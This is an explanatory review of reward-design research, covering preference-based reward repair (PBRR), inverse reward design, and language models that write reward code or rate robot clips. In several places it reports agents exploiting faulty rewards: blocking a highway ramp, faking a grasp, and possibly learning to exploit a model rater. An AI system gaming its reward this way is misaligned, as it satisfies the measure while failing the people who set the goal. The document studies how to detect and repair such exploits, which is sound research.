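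The written reward didn't need to be complete. In one task, a real robot arm had to pick up a block and carry it to a target. The written reward covered only moving the gripper closer to the block, and scripted comparisons in simulation supplied the rest. After 800,000 steps of simulated training, the real arm succeeded in 95% of attempts. An arm trained on comparisons alone, using PEBBLE, never succeeded.

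The agent still succeeded on the button task when the sign of the written reward was reversed. A reversed reward is informative because lower values reliably indicate better behaviour and the network can learn to invert them.

Cao and colleagues also ran a small test in which five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a task where a robot arm opens a window. Robots that started from a written reward learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with PEBBLE. However, the screen displayed each clip's total reward as a guide. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* found that showing people such numbers changes how they judge, so the display may have made the volunteers' answers more like a scripted teacher's.

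### Preference-Based Reward Repair

In most of these robot tasks, the written reward at least led the agent in a useful direction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted a method that also works when the written reward leads it somewhere bad. They published Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) in 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. The method needs a written reward and a reference policy, which can be a rough set of rules or an imitation of existing behaviour. It then works in rounds:

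1. Train an agent on the written reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Record episodes from this agent and the same number from the reference policy.
3. Ask for a comparison of every agent episode with every reference episode.
4. Refit the correction to all the comparisons so far, then start the next round.

Comparisons with the reference policy help to expose exploits, but the residual method of Cao and colleagues takes its pairs only from the current agent. In the tomato garden, that agent headed for the sprinkler in every episode, and in the better episodes it just passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the garden.

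PBRR also changes the loss. Let g(A) be the correction added up over episode A. The method minimises

preference loss + λ₁ × average of (g(A)² + g(B)²) over the pairs the written reward ranks correctly + λ₂ × average of g(winner)² over the pairs it ranks wrongly

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second applies to pairs that the written reward already ranks the same way as the rater, and penalizes any correction to either episode. The third applies to pairs that they rank differently, and penalizes changes to the episode the rater preferred, but not lowering the other episode's reward.

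Suppose the written reward gives the agent's episode 10 and the reference episode 6, but the rater prefers the reference. The preference loss is about 4.02. Lowering the agent's total by 6, to 4, or raising the reference's by 6, to 12, would reduce that loss to about 0.13. But raising the reference's total also adds 36 × λ₂ to the third term, so the fit favours lowering the agent's.

This choice affects what the agent tries next. Consider a task with three possible plans:

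| Plan | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 10 | 0 |
| Reference policy | 4 | 5 |
| Good plan | 8 | 9 |

The agent starts with the exploit, but the rater prefers the reference policy to it. If the correction lowers the exploit's written reward below 4, the agent switches to the good plan. If the correction instead raises the reference policy's written reward above 10, the agent copies that policy and earns a true reward of only 5.

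The method can also stop too early. Suppose a fourth plan has a written reward of 3 and a true reward of 12. Once the agent has adopted the good plan, the rater and the written reward both rank it above the reference policy. Because they no longer disagree, nothing prompts the agent to try the fourth plan. PBRR works best when the written reward is too high for bad behaviour. To allow for other faults, the researchers weaken the two extra terms as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

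The paper proves that once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of every possible pair of episodes from the two policies, with judgements that follow the regret model. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. A separate proof bounds the total loss during learning, but only for a version with extra exploration that the researchers didn't use in their main experiments.

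### Results on the four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the four tasks from 2022, using a different reference policy for each.

| Task | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | Imitates a few runs by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Insulin | Imitates a few runs by a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Imitates real governments' measures | 6,241 |
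| Tomatoes | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

The researchers compared PBRR with five other methods. One kept the written reward unchanged but penalised the agent for departing from the reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest. Two learned a reward from scratch and two used a residual reward, in each case one with such a penalty and one without. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best form of penalty, an advantage PBRR didn't have.

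After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every other method on three tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch on the fourth, highway merging. By the end, it had matched or beaten the others on all four tasks, and its agents had outperformed the reference policy on each. Its results were also steadier on every task except insulin. The other methods could get worse with more comparisons, which would be a serious problem for anyone who couldn't check the agent against a true reward.

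The main results average only three runs per method. The researchers later increased this to nine, though with fewer rounds on three of the tasks. On every task except highway merging, PBRR was significantly better in at least one round than each of the four methods that learned from comparisons. None of them significantly beat it after the first round of comparisons. PBRR's advantage on the other three tasks is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the highway result shows that a written reward doesn't always reduce the number of comparisons needed.

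Both of PBRR's changes contributed. Its results were lower and less steady with the ordinary preference loss. The two residual methods, when given the new loss, matched PBRR only on highway merging. The quality of the reference policy mattered less. A randomly initialised policy worked about as well, because the reference policy mainly provides a contrast with the agent's behaviour.

The written reward must contain some useful information. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato garden. They recommend learning from scratch in such cases. Cao and colleagues' method coped with random rewards on a robot task, but those rewards were random values on the same scale as the correction. A random network is a fixed function, which an agent can learn to exploit.

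The researchers also tested the repaired rewards by training new agents on them, some for longer than during the repair. Longer training gave the same or better results on highway merging and the pandemic task, but performance on the insulin task eventually declined. The repaired reward had worked for the behaviour that appeared during the repair, but further training led the agent to behaviour the repair hadn't covered, much as in the games with frozen reward models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new agents for only as long as during the repair. Collecting more comparisons during the extra training might be safer.

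### What simulated preferences leave out

A program, not people, made the comparisons in the PBRR experiments. It sampled each answer from a Bradley-Terry model of the true reward, and PBRR assumes the same model when it fits the correction. Its answers were sometimes wrong, mostly on close pairs, but they were always based on the true reward and could not be affected by a misleading camera angle. The experiments therefore test whether PBRR can repair a written reward when the comparisons are basically sound.

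Mistaken comparisons could make a good written reward worse. Suppose the reward correctly gives no credit for the fake grasp and some credit for nearly lifting the object. If raters prefer the fake grasp, the loss will lower the reward for nearly lifting the object. The researchers tested noisier answers in the tomato garden. A slight increase in noise made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise setting. At that setting, raters would judge a pair correctly 75% of the time if they would have judged it correctly 90% of the time before. These errors were random, unlike a mistake that every rater makes.

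People would also find these comparisons hard to make. The program compared whole episodes on three tasks, and thirds of an episode, each 1,920 steps long, on the insulin task. The 6,241 comparisons in one pandemic round come from only 158 episodes, so a person could answer them all by ranking those episodes, but ranking 158 lockdown histories is much harder than choosing between two short clips of a robot.

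### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* deals with faulty written rewards without any comparisons. Its method assumes that the designer chose a formula that works well in the situations they had in mind. For a possible true reward r, the chance that the designer would write formula w is proportional to

exp(β × V)

where V is the true value, under r, of the behaviour that w produces in those situations, and β represents how reliably the designer picks a good formula. The robot uses this to work out which true rewards are plausible.

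Suppose a designer thinks only about grass and paths, so the reward formula gives lava 0 by default. Lava might really be harmless, or crossing it might deserve a penalty of 100 points. Both possibilities predict the same behaviour on grass and paths, so if they were equally likely before the designer wrote the formula, they still are. A shortcut across lava that gains 5 points then has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (5 − 100), or −45, so the robot should go round.

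This protects against leaving out a criterion that the designer had no reason to consider, but not against a formula that already fails where the designer meant to use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their four tasks violate the method's main assumption. On the highway, for instance, rewarding average speed leads to a blockade in the setting the reward was written for. Comparisons can correct a formula like this. The two methods could also work together, because a designer can use the uncertainty about lava to choose which comparison to ask for next.

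### A fair test with real raters

Someone choosing between a written and a learned starting point needs to know which gives better behaviour for the same amount of human effort, counting time spent on both the formula and the ratings. In the two hours spent writing the backflip formula, OpenAI's backflip rater could have made at least 1,800 comparisons, so the formula would have to save that many to justify the time. If a usable formula already exists, it doesn't need to make up for any writing time.

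A fair test could give four groups six hours of human time per agent. The first would spend all six on comparisons and learn a reward from scratch. The second would spend two hours writing a reward and four repairing it with PBRR. The third would do the same with a residual reward instead of PBRR, and the fourth would spend all six writing and editing a reward by hand. At least ten designers should write rewards independently, since one unusually good or bad formula could decide the result. Every group that uses comparisons should have the same reference policy, and all four should have the same amount of training.

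Highway merging would be a good first task, because raters can see a blocked ramp on video and the researchers can measure commute times without revealing them to anyone. A second task should contain a fault that raters easily miss, such as a fake grasp filmed by one camera. The raters shouldn't see reward totals. The researchers would then freeze each reward, train new agents on it for several times as long, and have other people judge the results without knowing which method produced them.

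If repairing a written reward gives better behaviour than learning one from scratch on both tasks, and the advantage lasts through the longer training, designers should start with a written reward even when they have to write it themselves. If repair does better on the highway task but worse on grasping, the choice depends on whether raters can see the relevant faults. If learning from scratch does equally well in the same six hours, a written reward is worth using only when somebody has already written one.

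## Whether a language model can apply the criteria in place of people

A language model can read ordinary instructions, as a human rater does, and compare thousands of clips cheaply, as HERON's labelling program does. Researchers either have the model write the reward function as code, or have it compare clips and then fit a reward model to its answers.

### Writing the reward as code

The best-known system of the first kind is from 2023. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. For each task, the system works as follows:

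1. It gives GPT-4 a short description of the task, the code that defines the robot's state and actions, and some general tips on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each one that runs.
3. A fitness function, which is a measure of success supplied with the task, scores each agent.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
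5. The search stops after five rounds.

The researchers ran this search five times per task, so it could try up to 400 rewards. In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object. The first version of the reward added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewarded the hand for staying away. A revision replaced that term with exp(−10 × distance), which is 1 when the finger touches the object and about 0.37 at a distance of 0.1. A person could have caught the mistake by reading the code, as with any written reward.

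Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of the 29 tasks. The training settings had been tuned for the designers' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards and keep the ones that scored best on the measure used in the final comparison. The result is good evidence for combining a language model with a large search, but weaker evidence that the model understands a task better than its designer.

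Eureka also needs a written criterion before it can start. On 20 of the tasks, the fitness function records only whether the robot succeeded, which gives an untrained agent little to learn from. Eureka turns this into a reward that is easier to learn from, but doesn't decide what success means. When Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a humanoid robot's running, GPT-4 wrote a reward that produced a slower but steadier gait. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the gait Eureka had found using the fitness function alone.

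*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists later systems that changed how the search works by evolving the structure of the reward, using tree search or letting an AI agent inspect the source code. It adds that these systems leave the model to work out which incentive caused a failure.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much cheaper method that makes one to four requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 per reward. After a short training run, the model revises its reward code using the results, a diagnosis of what may have gone wrong and a list of common mistakes. The table shows how often agents succeeded on four grid-world tasks, averaged over ten runs.

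| Task | Reward for success only | Model's first attempt | Model's revised reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a room with lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The model's code helped most when a task had clear intermediate steps, and it lowered performance on the last two tasks. The model made some of the same mistakes that people make. One reward for the first task gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

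On the Hopper, the model's rewards made no clear difference. Agents averaged 453 with the standard reward, 485 with the model's first attempt and 472 with its revised one, and results varied by about 100 between runs. All three averages are lower than the reward an agent would get for standing still, so none of these agents had learned much. Agents trained on the standard reward reached 882 when given 600 extra episodes, which is how many the revision method can use on its short training runs.

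### Sensitivity to wording

In the same study, the contents of the prompt had a large effect on success. On the corridor task, success fell from 86.7% to 11.5% when the model received only the numerical results of the last attempt, without the diagnosis or the list of common mistakes. With the list but no diagnosis, success was 70.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the list, which was general advice that people had written in advance.

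In a stricter test, the researchers gave the model the same advice and a full description of the task's code before its first attempt. Revising the reward then made no statistically significant difference for any of the three models on either of the two tasks. More information could also lower the success rate. In five-run repeats of the corridor task, agents succeeded 55.2% of the time when the system described events in words and 86.8% when it didn't. Results varied widely between runs, so part of that gap may be chance.

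### Labelling clips from a description

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, used a language model as a rater. A simulated robot arm had to learn eight tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. The rater was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and the method has five steps:

1. A program turns each ten-step clip into text, listing the coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target.
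2. The model reads the goal and two clips, describes any difference between them, and answers 1, 2 or 0 for "unsure".
3. The program asks again with the clips in the opposite order, and discards the pair unless both answers favour the same clip.
4. The model writes an imaginary clip that achieves the goal better than the winner. The program stores this as another comparison, which the imaginary clip wins.
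5. PEBBLE fits a reward model to all the comparisons and trains the agent on it.

Each training run was limited to 2,000 queries. The researchers compared agents trained on the language model's labels with agents trained on scripted labels and agents trained directly on the hand-written reward, with five runs of each. Overall, the language model's labels worked about as well as the scripted ones, though agents learned more slowly on some tasks. Agents trained on the language model's labels also did as well as those trained on the hand-written reward at pressing a button and opening a drawer.

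These results are surprisingly good given how often the model disagreed with the scripted teacher. Tu and colleagues report agreement of 65% to 72% on four tasks, compared with about 50% for guessing. Without the second question, agreement was 60% to 66%. In the *B-Pref* experiments, learning methods often did badly when only a tenth of the answers were wrong. Some of the disagreements probably matter little, because the scripted teacher picks a winner even when two clips are almost identical.

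The imaginary clips probably explain more of the success. When the researchers left them out, the agents did notably worse, so the method depends on the model's ability to demonstrate a task as well as judge one. The prompt for these clips also includes criteria written by a person who knew how to do the task, such as that the gripper should move smoothly and reach the object before pushing it.

GPT-4o-mini cost about $2.19 per training run. At the 2017 team's rates, 2,000 human comparisons would cost about $14 and take roughly two to three hours. The saving is small for one run, but for eight tasks with five runs each, GPT-4o-mini would cost about $88 instead of $576 and save about 65 to 110 hours of rating.

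### Errors in judging motion

A language model that reads coordinates can miss what a person would see at once. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a robot door-opening task. In one, the gripper grasped the hinge side instead of the handle, and GPT-4o rated the clips equal. In the other, only one arm opened the door, but GPT-4o concluded from the coordinates that both had.

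A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, got those two pairs right but made other mistakes. It couldn't distinguish two failed attempts that looked alike at the end, although the arm had been heading for the handle in only one of them. It also missed a brief hesitation and a slight drift backwards, which were clear from the coordinates.

Some methods show the model even less. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) had a vision-language model compare single images instead of clips. This worked as well as scripted labels on six of seven tasks, including balancing a pole and straightening a rope, but did worse on the seventh, folding a cloth. Single images suited these tasks because the goal was usually visible in the final position. But a single image of a Hopper in mid-air doesn't show whether it is travelling right or left, so a model couldn't use it to apply the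 first criterion in the 2017 guide.

The results also depend on the setup. For the robot-arm tasks, *RL-VLM-F* made the arm invisible so that the model would focus on the object. When Tu and colleagues tried the method on the drawer task with the arm visible and random starting positions, the arm found the handle but didn't pull the drawer open.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *VARP* (2025) adds a sketch of the robot's path to the image. *PRIMT* gives one model selected frames and another the coordinates, then combines their answers according to each model's confidence and how much the clips differ. Its agents were competitive with those trained on scripted labels across eight tasks, including making the Hopper stand. Giving one model both the frames and the coordinates worked poorly.

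### Agreement with people

Most of these studies measure a model's accuracy against a scripted teacher, whose labels depend only on what its reward includes. Tests against human judgements are rarer. *PRIMT* collected expert labels for 200 pairs of clips from a button-pressing task, and found that models' labels generally matched the experts' more often when the clips differed more clearly.

In the largest test, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026, *RoboReward*) had 22 vision-language models watch 2,831 recordings of real robots and score each robot's progress from 1 to 5. A small model the researchers had trained for the task did best, with an average error of 0.67 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2.

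People checked every score in this test, but they accepted or rejected a proposed score rather than giving their own. The researchers dropped any recording whose score the checker rejected, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The benchmark also predates the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from a person, from their own model or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

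| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With only 20 trials, the gaps between the person and the RoboReward model could be due to chance, but the gaps between the person and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 are too large for that. The person also gave a simpler reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. Gemini, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, had an average error below one point on the benchmark but was a poor substitute for a person on these tasks.

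The RoboReward model also needed human judgement. Its 45,000 training examples included human progress scores from one large data set and examples that a program made by shortening successful recordings or changing the instruction. *Preference VLM* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about comparisons. Filtering out a vision-language model's doubtful labels did not help significantly, and the model first had to be adapted with some human labels. It could then reduce the human feedback needed for similar new tasks by 75%.

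### Priorities and tiebreakers

None of these studies tested whether a model follows the order of a ranked list like the Hopper guide. The prompts mostly state one goal, such as pressing a button. Models may have particular trouble with tiebreakers, because they have to recognise that two clips are tied on the first criterion before moving on to the second, and they judge similar clips least reliably. In the study by Tu and colleagues, the program discarded 34% to 38% of pairs because the model didn't choose the same winner twice. A tiebreaker would be most useful for pairs like these.

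If people don't state the priorities, the model determines them. In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave several language models the same task description and asked each to write a program that scores whole clips. The programs used different criteria, defined the same criteria differently and weighted them differently. The method then combines their scores, giving more influence to programs whose scores differ more between the clips.

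Suppose one program scores clips A and B at 6 and 4, and another scores them at 3 and 7. If the setting for how much indecision to allow is 0.5, a typical value, the combined belief is 0.35 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.15 for no preference. B wins because the second program's scores are further apart, even though that program may rank speed above safety. *PrefCLM* can revise the programs when a user describes what they want, so people can correct such priorities.

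It might be safer to ask the model about one criterion at a time and let a program apply the ranking. In *MAPL*, a model judged single criteria more accurately than overall behaviour. For the Hopper, a program could measure progress and height exactly, and the model would judge only qualities that are hard to measure, such as how natural the movement looks. But if the model recognised only 70% of real ties, the next criterion would decide at most 70% of the pairs it should.

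Chatbot developers already use a version of this approach. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues split a safety policy into narrow statements, such as "the answer contains an apology". A language model judged each statement, and the researchers added a weighted sum of the results to a reward model for helpfulness. On a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, the chatbot scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist for each question as the main reward, and *EvoIdeator* (2026) does something similar for research ideas. Asking narrow questions probably works for control too, as the *MAPL* results suggest. The judgments may be less accurate there, because a model is given a chatbot's whole answer but only selected frames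 or coordinates of a robot's movement.

### What people still have to supply

Language models make it easier to switch between written and learned criteria, but they don't remove the choice. With Eureka, people write the measure of success and the language model writes a reward that helps an agent reach it. That reward is still a formula that someone can read and edit, and like any written formula it can leave something out. When a language model labels clips, people write the goal and a neural network learns the reward from those labels, so the reward is as hard to inspect as one learned from human ratings.

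A model could replace raters who mainly apply instructions, which was part of the contractors' job in 2017. It is less clear whether a model can replace people who discover what they want by watching, like the person who prefers a good landing without having thought about landings beforehand. A language model may also prefer the good landing, since it has learned from a great deal of human writing. But researchers would still need to ask a particular group of people to find out whether the model shares their preferences.

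To settle whether human ratings are still necessary, researchers could have people, a program and a language model apply the same ranked list of criteria to the same clips. The clips should include close pairs and faults visible only in motion. The researchers should compare how often the model agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. They should also swap the top two criteria, and check whether the model's answers stay the same when the list is reworded without changing its meaning.

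The researchers should then train some agents on human labels and others on the same number of model labels, and ask new people to judge the results without knowing which labels were used. Reliably detecting a gap as large as the one between 75% and 50% on the toy-monkey task would take about 60 trials for each source of reward, three times as many as the *RoboReward* team ran. Training should also continue well after the agents first succeed, with the model still labelling new clips. If human judges see continued improvement, people may only need to write the criteria and check a sample of the labels. If the model's ratings keep rising while the human judges' ratings fall, the agents have learned to exploit the model, and training still needs human ratings.
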